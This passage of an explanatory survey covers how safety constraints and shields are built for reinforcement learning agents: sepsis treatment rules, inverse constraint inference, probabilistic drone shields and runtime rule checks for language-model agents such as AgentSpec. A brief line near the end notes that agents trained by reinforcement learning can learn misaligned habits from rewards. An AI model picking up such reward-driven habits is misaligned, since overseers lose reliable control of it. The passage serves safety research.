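Members of the team behind the AI Clinician wrote safety rules for it by hand. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), they call this "highly challenging" because experts have no consensus on sepsis and there is no good simulator for finding the limits. They chose four hazards based on the literature and expert opinion. Like the TurtleBot3's rules, each pairs a range of measurements with a forbidden action. The last column shows how often clinicians took the forbidden action when the patient's measurements were in that range.

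| Patient's condition | Forbidden action | Clinicians did it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Low arterial pressure and low central venous pressure | no fluids | 53.8% |
| Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | highest fluid dose | 37.4% |

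Clinicians almost never gave the highest vasopressor dose to patients with high blood pressure, so the rule against this probably reflects real agreement. But they gave little or no treatment for very low pressure more than half the time. Some of those decisions were surely mistakes made in haste. Festor and colleagues also think doctors tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and that the data include some dying patients whom doctors were no longer trying to save. The high-pressure rule has exceptions too, because certain patients with bleeding around the brain need abnormally high pressure.

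Even where a rule is right in principle, its numbers are uncertain. Festor and colleagues found no clear threshold for low or high blood pressure, so they repeated their comparison with a range of values. They also needed to know whether a patient had too little fluid in the circulation, but the nearest measurement in their data was central venous pressure, which they call a poor proxy. By contrast, the TurtleBot3's rules depended on one distance, which the robot's laser could measure directly.

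They then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points, chosen by trial and error, for each hazardous decision. Clinicians had made 21,489 such decisions in the data. The original system would have made 20,079, and the retrained one would still have made 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians.

In sepsis treatment, harm can also take weeks to appear. If a patient dies on day 60 after 18 blocks of treatment, the reward does not show which dose did the harm, or whether any did. With insulin, a glucose reading a few hours later usually shows whether the dose was harmful. Sepsis treatment also has no cautious dose to fall back on. Google could keep the agent controlling its cooling systems within a narrow range by using some extra electricity, but too little vasopressor can leave a patient's organs without enough blood.

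### Disagreement about vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a more recent reinforcement learning study, examines only when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for sepsis patients already receiving norepinephrine. It used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while clinicians had given it to 31%, according to a summary by Lesnick. The model also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose than clinicians did. When treatment happened to match the model's recommendation, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment for differences between patients.

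As with the AI Clinician, this result comes from comparing past records. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah points out that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes that earlier randomised trials found no significant effect of vasopressin on mortality.

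Specialists also draw different conclusions from other records. ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes an analysis in which each hour's delay raised the risk of death by 2%. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* holds that outcomes depend on the severity of the shock, not on arbitrary time limits. A rule against withholding vasopressin when the model recommends it would classify the treatment of more than half the patients in the data as unsafe, but a rule based on usual practice would forbid what may be the better treatment.

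Designers can have a panel of clinicians decide which treatments count as unsafe. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study with clinicians, the researchers designed unsafe recommendations that most clinicians would find inappropriate and had independent intensive-care doctors confirm them. They acknowledge the objection that these labels are subjective because sepsis treatment has no ground truth. A panel can reliably identify gross errors, but it is less useful for judging a system meant to improve on current practice, because a better treatment may look as odd to the panel as a worse one.

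### Inferring constraints from doctors' decisions

Fang and colleagues also tried simple hand-written limits for sepsis. Their rule penalized the policy for giving more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours or more than 1 µg of vasopressor per kilogram per minute. The resulting policy never gave more than 0.0011 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, though typical doses are 0.1 to 0.2. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the rule, which treats all patients and all excesses alike. But the rule doesn't penalize a dose of 0.2, so it doesn't directly explain such low doses. The policy may instead have learned to imitate the treatment of patients whose records contain no violation, many of whom were not very ill.

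The main alternative is to work out the limits from what doctors did. A robot can collect rules from its own failures, but a hospital can't let an agent harm patients for the same purpose. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define this approach as inferring the unstated constraints that experts obey from examples of their behaviour. The usual method assumes that experts prefer courses of treatment with a high reward but never choose one that breaks a constraint. The probability of N recorded courses τ₁ to τ_N under a constraint C is then

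p(records | C) = (1/Z^N) · Π exp[R(τᵢ)] · I(τᵢ)

where R is the reward, I is 1 if a course obeys the constraint and 0 if it does not, and Z is the sum of exp[R] over all permitted courses. The program looks for the constraint that makes the records most probable.

In this invented example, doctors choose between three doses with rewards of 1, 2 and 3.

| Dose | Reward | exp(reward) | Expected share, no constraint | Expected share, high dose forbidden |
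| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1 | 2.7 | 9% | 27% |
| Medium | 2 | 7.4 | 24% | 73% |
| High | 3 | 20.1 | 67% | 0% |

Suppose that in 100 records, 27 patients received the low dose, 73 the medium dose and none the high dose. Without a constraint, we would expect doctors to choose the high dose about 67 times, so the program infers that a constraint forbids it.

Real records contain too many possible courses of treatment to list, so Fang and colleagues replace the table with neural networks:

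1. They take the records of 14,313 sepsis patients as examples of good treatment.
2. They train a generative model to imitate the doctors' doses and predict how the patient will respond.
3. They ask this model for courses of treatment with an unusually high total reward. They treat the results as violations, on the theory that an agent has to break rules to do so much better than the experts.
4. They train a cost function to be low on the doctors' records and high on the generated violations.
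5. They train a policy to maximise the reward while keeping the cost below a limit.

The cost function takes a patient's whole history as input, because doctors treat patients with the same current measurements differently depending on what happened before. An interval of measurements in a single block could not express this difference.

An earlier learned policy recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 µg in 7.4% of cases, compared with 2.3% for doctors, and changed the dose by more than 0.75 µg between blocks in 21% of cases. The new policy avoided both such high doses and such large changes. Fang and colleagues say it is not overly conservative, but its highest dose for any patient was 0.11 µg, near the bottom of the typical range. That maximum is also hard to reconcile with the average errors they report, 1.13 for their policy and 0.32 for giving no vasopressor, because a policy that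 never exceeds 0.11 µg should be about as close to the doctors' doses as one that gives none.

To judge whether the policy would save lives, they took equal numbers of survivors and patients who died, and selected the half whose treatment was closest to the policy. If the policy were unrelated to survival, 50% of that half would be survivors. The figure was 51.2% for the earlier policy and 60.0% for the new one, but the same algorithm reached 58.9% without any constraint, so the inferred constraint accounts for about one of the nine points gained. With another algorithm, a constraint written by the language model GPT-4 scored 57.9%, against 54.5% for the inferred one. The measure also favours policies that give low doses, because patients who needed little vasopressor were more likely to survive.

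### Avoided doses and harmful doses

The best argument for this approach is that doctors know more than they can write down. They may withhold a drug because of a combination of signs that no guideline mentions, and their records show the decision. Fang and colleagues found that the inferred cost rises when measurements such as blood pressure or lactate leave their normal range, and that patients with higher costs died more often. Fang and colleagues attribute these deaths largely to poor decisions. However, a cost that rises with how sick the patient is would show the same pattern even if every doctor had acted perfectly.

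Doctors avoid treatments for many reasons other than harm. In the data behind *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, they gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time, probably because it is standard to give several litres of fluid first. Whether fluids should come first is debated, and an algorithm that treats this habit as a safety constraint favours one side only because it was customary when the hospital collected its data.

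The formula favors this mistake because forbidding a course of treatment that appears in no record makes Z smaller and changes nothing else, which always makes the records more probable. Suppose the program has only five records, all with the medium dose. Forbidding the high dose gives them a probability of 0.73⁵, or about 0.21. Forbidding the low dose as well raises this to 1, although nothing suggests that the low dose is harmful. Without a limit, the method forbids everything that doctors did not do. Somebody has to decide how much it may forbid, and that number can't be calculated from the records.

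Several constraints can also fit the same records equally well. If every patient from whom doctors withheld a high dose was over 80 and had heart disease, the reason may have been age, heart disease or both. The program then can't determine whether the constraint applies to a 50-year-old with heart disease. A wrong reward also makes constraints hard to identify. Fang and colleagues reward improvement in a standard score of organ failure. If doctors also wanted to spare patients a side effect that the score leaves out, the program would infer a prohibition from that preference. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses constraint inference with several objectives.

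Fang and colleagues list the assumption that the doctors acted optimally as a limitation of their work. This limitation is serious because Festor and colleagues, using the same hospital database, found that very low blood pressure was left untreated, or nearly so, in more than half of cases. A method that treats those records as expert examples will learn that leaving it untreated is permitted. Comparing hospitals might help to distinguish treatments that doctors avoid out of habit from those that are harmful, since a treatment that one hospital avoids and another uses without ill effect is probably not dangerous. In HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, Romain Pirracchio, the senior author of the vasopressin study, describes substantial differences between hospitals and countries, so there is plenty of variation to compare. But hospitals also differ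 in how ill their patients are, so researchers would still need trials on patients to confirm an inferred constraint. The review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* finds that few AI models for sepsis have shown better outcomes in prospective studies.

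## Shields when the dynamics are unknown

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a delivery drone as its running example. Everybody agrees that the drone must not hit a building, whereas doctors disagree about which sepsis treatments are harmful. The difficulty with the drone is that nobody knows exactly what the wind will do.

The overview divides the drone's surroundings into a grid of cells, with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F. At each step the drone tries to move one cell north, east, south or west, but a southwest wind may push it off course. If it flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p, and the wind carries it to 5B with probability 1 − p. The designer can easily write the safety rule that cells containing buildings are unsafe. But a shield also has to keep the drone out of cells from which the wind can force it into a building, and the designer hasn't listed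 those.

### Working backwards from the building

A computer can find the dangerous cells by working backward from the unsafe ones, assuming the worst possible wind. In each round, it marks a cell as dangerous if, whatever action the drone takes there, the wind could push it into an unsafe cell or one already marked as dangerous. It stops when a round finds no new cells.

Suppose a building fills cells 5A to 5D. To keep the example small, the drone can fly only north or east, and the wind can turn either move into a northeast one.

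1. The first round adds 4A, 4B and 4C. From 4A, for example, flying east hits the building, and flying north can end in 5B. Cell 4D stays off the list because a flight north from there ends in 4E or 5E, which are both free.
2. The second round adds 3A and 3B. From 3B, flying north can end in 4C, and flying east ends in 4B or 4C.
3. The third round adds 2A, where flying north can end in 3B and flying east ends in 3A or 3B.
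4. The fourth round adds nothing. From 1A, a flight north ends in 1B or 2B, and neither is dangerous.

A drone in 2A is therefore in danger even though it is three columns from the building. If the wind diverts three flights north in a row, the drone passes through 3B and 4C and crashes in 5D. The list also depends on what the drone can do. If it could hold its position in any wind, none of the six cells would be dangerous.

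For this calculation, the designer needs to know where each action can lead, but not how likely each outcome is. The overview mentions a lack of data on probabilities as one reason to use a worst-case model. But a worst-case shield treats a gust that comes once a year like one that comes every minute. If the drone has to take off from 2A, no action is safe in the worst case, so no shield can give an absolute guarantee.

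A probabilistic shield tolerates some risk. It permits an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most ε, provided that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The computer again works backwards, but now it calculates a probability for each cell. Let d be the probability that the wind diverts a flight, and x(4B) the lowest crash probability that the drone can achieve from 4B. Flying north is the better choice there, so

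x(4B) = (1 − d) · x(4C) + d · x(5C)

Cell 5C contains the building, so x(5C) is 1. If d is 0.05, then x(4C) is 0.05, because one diversion from there causes a crash and otherwise the drone gets past the building. This gives x(4B) = 0.95 · 0.05 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.0975. The table shows the results for all six cells, with a horizon long enough for the drone to get past the building.

| Cell | Round in which it becomes dangerous in the worst case | Crash probability if d = 0.05 | Crash probability if d = 0.35 |
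| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4A | 1 | 0.143 | 0.73 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.098 | 0.58 |
| 4C | 1 | 0.050 | 0.35 |
| 3A | 2 | 0.007 | 0.28 |
| 3B | 2 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| 2A | 3 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |

With a threshold of 0.1, only 4A remains dangerous when d = 0.05, but every cell except 2A is dangerous when d = 0.35. The building, the drone and the rule are the same in both columns, so a designer who misjudges the wind gets the wrong shield.

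A shield that tolerates a little risk can work better than one that tolerates none. In one of the overview's demonstrations, the wind in each cell had a 5% chance of displacing the drone, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. Agents with risk thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned to fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls. An agent with a threshold of zero flew all the way around the buildings, and an agent without a shield took the shortest and riskiest path. The two agents that tolerated some risk learned faster and collected more reward than either of these. All the shields had the correct 5% figure from the start.

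The usual probabilistic shield also ignores risks that the agent has already taken. Suppose an agent chooses four times between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which has a 10% chance of disaster. The designer wants to keep the total risk at or below 10%. At each step the shield permits B, because choosing A from then on would keep the remaining risk at 10%. An agent that picks B every time has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

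### What 20 trials can show

The overview warns that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model", which for the drone means relative to d. A designer who doesn't know d can estimate it from trials.

Suppose the drone flies north 20 times and the wind diverts it once. The estimated probability of a diversion is 1/20 = 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the shield permits a flight north from 4C. But 20 trials are too few to estimate the probability of a rare event reliably. If the true probability were 0.2, twice the threshold, 20 trials would still contain two or fewer diversions about one time in five, and the shield would permit the flight.

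A confidence interval takes this uncertainty into account. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. With n trials and a permitted error probability δ, the margin on either side of the estimate is

η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. For 20 trials, η is √(3.69/40), or about 0.30, so the true probability could be as high as 0.35. A cautious shield has to use the last column of the table and block the flight from 4C. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1 at the same observed rate requires a margin of 0.05, which takes about 738 trials.

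Hoeffding's inequality is simple but requires more trials than necessary. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method for counts, gives an upper limit of about 0.25 for one diversion in 20 trials, and 160 trials with eight diversions would bring the limit below 0.1. But a shield relies on many such estimates being right at once. A grid of 36 cells with four actions and two outcomes per action has 288 transitions. If all the intervals together are to hold with 95% confidence, each can have only 1/288 of the permitted 5% chance of error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the drone then needs about 1,870 trials of each action in each cell, or about 270,000 in total.

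These trials can cause the accidents the shield is meant to prevent. Every diversion from 4C ends in the building, so 738 trials there would destroy about 37 drones. The designer could measure the wind over an open field instead, but would have to assume it blows the same way between buildings.

### Trials in a simulator

One solution is to learn the dynamics in a simulator, so that only simulated drones crash. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries every action in every state of a simulator many times, records where each action leads, and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each transition. The result is a robust Markov decision process, which has a set of possible probabilities for each transition instead of a single number.

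The shield treats the choice from this set as a game. The agent picks an action, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst probabilities that the data allow. Unlike the worst-case wind in the grid, this opponent can't make every flight go wrong. If the interval for the probability of a diversion runs from 0.02 to 0.12, the opponent can choose at most 0.12.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also give the shield a memory for risk. The agent starts with a budget equal to the tolerated probability of breaking the rule. It may choose only actions for which the expected remaining budget, under the opponent's worst probabilities, is no larger than the current one. In the example with four choices, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it picks B, disaster uses up a budget of 1 with probability 0.1, so the budget v for the other case has to satisfy

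0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · v ≤ 0.1

This forces v to be 0, and the agent has to choose A from then on. If the data allow the risk of B to be as high as 0.15, the agent can no longer choose B with certainty, but it can still choose B with a probability of two thirds, since ⅔ · 0.15 = 0.1, as long as it takes no risks afterwards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, every policy the shield permits is safe for all the models in the set, and the shield doesn't rule out any safe policy.

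They tested the method on two variants of each of three tasks: a media streaming problem, a grid world with bombs and the video game Pacman. The program took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state, and the overall confidence level was 95%. For comparison, they also computed shields from the true probabilities and from simple estimates like the 0.05 for the drone.

Agents with shields based on simple estimates often earned high rewards, but with small to moderate samples they frequently missed the required probability of safety. Agents with shields based on intervals met that requirement in the tests. They earned less at first, but as samples accumulated, their rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the threshold, so learning couldn't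 start.

The proof is stronger evidence of safety than the tests, because each evaluation had only 15 episodes. Even if none of the 15 had a violation, the true violation rate per episode could be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence.

The method also requires knowing which transitions are possible. No number of trials can prove that a transition never happens. If one gust in a thousand carries the drone two cells instead of one, there is about a 48% chance that 738 flights will miss it. In some experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues supply the graph, which lists the states that each action can lead to. In others, they supply a minimum probability, p_min, and assume that every possible transition is at least that likely. With a known p_min, the program can calculate when it has sampled enough to have seen every outcome. But a designer who doesn't know the wind has no obvious way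 to find p_min.

The largest assumption is that designers have a simulator, which, as with CROP, takes knowledge of the dynamics to build. Sampling is still useful because a simulator can produce realistic gusts even when nobody can state the probability of a crash from 4C directly. It lets designers build a shield from knowledge that exists only inside a program. If the simulated wind is too gentle, though, the 95% applies only to that wind, and taking more samples just makes the designer more confident in the wrong number.

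### Records of past flights

Galesloot and colleagues build a shield from existing records, such as a company's years of drone flights, without any new trials. They calculate an interval for the probability of each recorded transition. They then find the worst-case probability that each action leads to an unsafe state before the agent reaches its target, and block actions for which that probability is too high. Finally, they look for a policy that uses only the remaining actions and performs better than the one that produced the records.

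This method extends an older one for improving an existing policy. The older method copies the existing policy wherever there are few records, because it assumes that policy is safe. Galesloot and colleagues drop this assumption and apply the shield to the existing policy too. If that policy flies east in 4C one time in ten and the shield blocks that action, the new policy redistributes the 10% probability among the permitted actions.

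They tried the method on four simulated tasks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. Three were small, with 26 to 64 states. In one of these, "Wet Chicken", a boat earns more the closer it drifts to the edge of a waterfall. The fourth was a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states. In Pacman, the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better on average than the average of all runs without one, at every dataset size. Shields helped most when data were scarce, because policies trained on few records often chose unsafe actions that looked good.

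The shielded policies were safe partly because they did very little. On Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies trained on small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

Because the threshold stayed fixed, more data made the shielded version of the old policy perform worse in some tasks. The added data narrowed the intervals, so the shield permitted more actions. Galesloot and colleagues chose thresholds that suited small datasets and acknowledge that one that works for all sizes is hard to find.

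The shield formally guarantees, with 90% confidence, that every permitted action keeps future risk below the threshold. This guarantee assumes that each state has at least one such action. Where none exists, the program permits the actions closest to the threshold, and the guarantee no longer applies. The shield also ignores past risk, so it has the same weakness as the shield in the example with four choices.

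The main difficulty in practice is that careful flying produces few records of risky situations. If a company's drones always kept well away from buildings, its files contain hardly any flights from 4C. The interval there stays wide, and the shield blocks the cell even if it is harmless. In the experiments, the records came from policies that acted at random half the time, or 95% of the time on Wet Chicken. Such policies explore widely and have many accidents, which is acceptable in a simulation. Stored data let the designer avoid new accidents only if they already include accidents or near misses. The designer must also supply the graph, and a gust missing from it is impossible in the model however many records there are.

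### Learning the shield during training

An agent with neither a simulator nor records has to learn about the wind while it flies. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with a shield built from the graph alone. The agent explores under this shield while the program counts where each action leads. Every 1,000 episodes, the program computes a new shield from the counts.

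A cautious shield blocks the trials that would show it to be too cautious. Suppose the data so far put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the designer tolerates at most 20%. A pessimistic shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, so the agent never tries it again and the interval never shrinks. An optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and permits the action, so the agent collects data that narrows the estimate. If the true risk is 28%, however, the agent will have more accidents than the designer tolerates in the process.

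Brorholt and colleagues mostly use a pessimistic shield, but in 5% of steps they let the agent ignore it and pick any action at random. They deliberately allow occasional unsafe actions because, when they restricted random choices to permitted actions, the agent stopped exploring as soon as it had one acceptable route, and in two of the five test tasks it missed better ones. The shield also offers little protection at the beginning. Until the first update, nearly every action appears too risky, so the shield falls back on permitting any action within one percentage point of the safest one.

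The results vary widely between tasks, and caution about unfamiliar actions doesn't always make an agent safer. In one task, an agent flying an aircraft had to keep its vertical distance from another plane that changed altitude at random. When it trained under the default shield, which had a threshold of 5% for each decision, its final policies had an unsafe encounter in about 8.3% of episodes. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early and flew it often. This narrowed the interval for that route's risk, while better routes still had wide intervals and looked worse, so the shield kept the agent on the route with the known risk. Updating the shield every 250 episodes raised the figure to 12.9%, and updating it every 2,000 lowered it to 7.0%, perhaps because the agent had more time to explore before the shield confined it. In another task, with a gravity well,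 frequent updates were safer. Updating every 250 episodes led to no unsafe episodes, while updating every 2,000 led to 8.2%.

How far ahead the shield looks also matters. In the "crossroads" task, the agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and on the other the agent earns more but may slip into an unsafe state. In the gravity task, the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints close to the well. The table gives averages over 100 training runs.

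| Steps ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

With a horizon of 75 steps, the crossroads shield was as bad as with six, and with 100 it was perfect. The designer knows the length of this road and can choose the horizon accordingly. When the dynamics are unknown, it is unclear how long harm takes to arrive, and the results at 75 steps would not have suggested trying 100. Lengthening the horizon as a precaution can also reduce reward, as in the gravity task, where the agent lost nearly all of it.

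*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) explicitly assumes that there is some finite number of steps H within which every unsafe action can be recognized as too risky. Its examples are a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance and a submarine that fails to surface before its oxygen runs out. The assumption is reasonable for both, and for a drone that would hit a wall within a few seconds, but it would be harder to defend for a drug whose side effects appear after weeks.

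RECREG simultaneously trains a task policy to earn reward and a recovery policy only to avoid unsafe states. Before the agent takes an action chosen by the task policy, the program estimates the probability of harm if the agent takes that action and then follows the recovery policy. If the estimate exceeds the limit for that step, the recovery policy takes over. The limits for all steps have to add up to the total risk allowed. For a total of 5% over 20 steps, an even split allows 0.25% per step, which Goodall and Belardinelli say is usually too cautious.

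The program can make this estimate in three ways, depending on what the designer knows. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, it calculates the risk exactly, and the agent is safe from the first episode. If not, the program can count transitions and build a model, or it can learn the risk of each action directly from experience without a model. The guarantee for the version that counts transitions requires the agent to try every action in every state on the order of

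(H/ε′)² · |S| · ln(|A||S|/δ)

times, where ε′ is the permitted error in the risk estimate, |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions and δ sets the confidence. For the drone, with 36 cells, four actions, H = 10, ε′ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 2.9 million, leaving aside a constant factor. Formulas like this usually overstate what a program needs in practice. But "every action in every state" includes flying east from 4C, so the agent would earn its guarantee by hitting the building millions of times. The guarantee for the version without a model applies only in the long run, after the estimates have converged.

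The recovery policy must also be good enough at the start to keep the agent within the total risk from every initial state. Luo and Ma's barrier certificates likewise depended on someone providing a safe initial policy.

In tests on small tasks such as grid worlds and Pacman, RECREG reached the required probability of safety almost everywhere, with some shortfalls in the larger tasks. The safety figures are averages over the last 100 training episodes, so they don't measure how many accidents the agent had while it was learning. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG, with known dynamics, to an earlier shield that divides a risk budget among possible next states, like the one by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in one grid world, because the agent had simpler choices to learn. The earlier shield rules out no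 safe policy in theory, but it can still make the best one hard to find.

Another version of RECREG is designed for tasks with too many states to count, such as the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. A neural network learns to predict how the game will continue, and the program estimates risk by using these predictions to simulate the two policies. The agents earned more reward than those trained with comparable methods and kept violations low. The safety results carry over only if the network predicts accurately, which no number of visits to a state can guarantee.

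### Smoothness and hidden parameters

Methods that count transitions all treat each cell separately, so a thousand flights from 3C don't help predict what happens in 4C. A designer who assumes that neighbouring places behave alike needs far less data. For example, if the wind pushes a drone 0.5 metres off course when it is 30 metres from a building, and 0.6 metres when it is 20 metres away, most people would expect about 0.7 metres at 10 metres.

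Gaussian processes make this kind of inference precise. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown quantity at a new point from measurements at other points, with a standard deviation that grows with distance from those measurements. If the model predicts a drift of 0.7 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, a shield with a margin of three standard deviations allows for a drift of up to 1.3 metres. The drone can begin far from the walls, where drifting does no harm, and move closer as the uncertainty shrinks. This is a better way to make the trials safely than counting.

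The standard deviation is trustworthy only if the designer has correctly judged how sharply the wind can change from place to place. The air behind a building may be almost still while there is a strong gust a metre past the corner. If the model is fitted only to data from the still air, under the assumption that wind changes gradually, it will predict a small drift at the corner with a small standard deviation. The designer would need measurements at the corner to discover the mistake. Marzari and colleagues ran into the same problem with ε-retrain, whose assumption that nearby states are similarly risky can fail in a power grid.

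Some guarantees need further knowledge. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that one learning method with Gaussian processes relies on the model's prior, which is the set of assumptions built into it before any data are used, and on a known Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function is like the energy of a system with friction, in that the system settles down as long as the function's value keeps falling. They consider such functions hard to construct in practice.

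Sometimes the designer understands a system except for one or two numbers, such as the deceleration b of the braking car. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, describe a shield that infers such hidden parameters during operation. Before deployment, they train a set of neural networks g₁ to g_k as building blocks. During operation, the program predicts the next state as a weighted sum of them:

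s′ = b₁ · g₁(s, a) + … + b_k · g_k(s, a)

The program chooses the weights that best fit the most recent observations. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so solving it takes little time, and the networks don't change. In the simplest case, the only weight is the braking deceleration, b. If b is set to 8 m/s² but the car loses only 4 m/s in each second of full braking, the program halves b, and at 20 m/s the shield intervenes 50 metres from the wall instead of 25.

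Because the predictions are never perfect, Kwon and colleagues add a safety margin using conformal prediction, the method that Scarbro and colleagues applied to perception errors. The program calculates the margin from the sizes of its past prediction errors. With 19 past errors and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, it uses the 18th smallest. This works if the next error comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A car that drives from dry asphalt onto ice violates that condition, so Kwon and colleagues use a version that adjusts the margin over time.

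They report that, in standard simulated safety tasks, their method balanced reward and safety better than the methods they compared it with, including under hidden parameter values absent from training. The theory relates prediction errors to the average rate of unsafe steps, so it allows occasional violations.

Inferring a parameter takes at least a few observations, and they have to come early enough to act on. A car learns how slippery the road is by braking. If it first brakes 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, it learns too late that it needs 50 metres to stop. The designer could have the car test its brakes regularly, or assume wet roads until it has evidence of dry ones, but this again requires knowing in advance that friction varies. The building blocks also have to cover whatever changes. Networks trained on different levels of friction may fit a burst tyre badly, even if they fit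 a wet road well.

### Unsafe states still come from the designer

These methods replace knowledge of the dynamics with data and weaker assumptions, but none of them learns what counts as harm.

| Method | What stands in for known dynamics | What the designer specifies about harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | samples of every action in every state, and either the graph or a minimum probability | labels for the states, a temporal logic formula and the tolerated probability of breaking it |
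| Galesloot and colleagues | stored runs and the graph | unsafe states, target states and a risk threshold |
| Brorholt and colleagues | trials during training and the graph | the set of safe states and a risk threshold |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | trials during training and a finite horizon | labels for the states, an automaton that recognises forbidden sequences, and the total risk |
| Kwon and colleagues | pre-trained networks and recent observations | a cost function that marks unsafe states, and the tolerated rate of unsafe steps |

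Gaussian processes don't change this either, since a model of the wind contains no information about whether hitting a building is bad.

For many machines, the remaining task is easy. The drone's designer marks the buildings on a map and doesn't have to work out that 2A is dangerous. Marchesini and colleagues conceded that rules are hard to write for agents with unknown dynamics, but these methods show that a designer can sometimes leave the difficult part of the rule to a computer. The designer still has to know the graph, which is partial knowledge of the dynamics. Brorholt and colleagues reasonably call this much more realistic than knowing the exact probabilities, but their shield can't correct the error if a designer forgets that a gust can carry the drone two cells.

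A shield would seem especially useful for the four-legged robot for which Marzari and colleagues thought hand-written rules infeasible, because a fall is easy to define but hard to predict. However, the methods with guarantees for finite samples need data on the actions in each combination of joint positions. If the robot has 12 joints and the designer divides the range of each into ten positions, there are a trillion combinations before counting speeds. For a robot like this, the designer has to rely on smoothness or on a neural network's predictions.

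Specifying harm can also take more thought than marking buildings. One Seaquest rule forbids the submarine from running out of oxygen, being hit, or surfacing without a diver after it first leaves the surface. Another requires it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The program can learn how the submarine moves, but someone who knows the game had to specify the 30-step limit.

In sepsis treatment, nobody can specify the unsafe region with confidence. Hospitals have plenty of stored data, which a shield like the one by Galesloot and colleagues could in principle use to estimate how likely each dose is to leave a patient with dangerously low blood pressure. But someone would first have to decide whether the unsafe region begins at 65 mmHg or at 55.

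## Language-model agents that use tools

A language model can act on the world if a program carries out the commands it writes. Such an agent can run code, browse the web, edit files or send money from an account. Its designer has no fixed list of measurements to write rules about. Doctors treating sepsis disagree about thresholds but know which measurements to set them for. The TurtleBot3's policy receives 13 numbers, and a rule can restrict each of them to an interval. A language-model agent receives text of any length, including the user's request, files, web pages and the results of earlier commands. Whether deleting a file is unsafe depends on who owns it, whether a copy exists and what the user asked for.

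Companies train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, and the agents can learn bad habits from the rewards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it is working to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour. The violation penalty that Marchesini and colleagues used would be hard to apply to these agents, because it requires sampling random points from a rule's range, and nobody knows how to draw a random sample of "all emails the user would not want to send". Many designers instead put the rules in a separate program that checks each action before the agent takes it.

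### A trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce a small language for such rules. In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The user means a son called Bob, but the agent might one day pick a new employee with the same name. This rule guards against the mistake:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
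enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an event, here an attempt to transfer money. The check is a condition, and the exclamation mark means "not", so the rule applies if the recipient is not a family member. The last part is the response, which here is to pause the program and ask the user to confirm the transfer. Other rules stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

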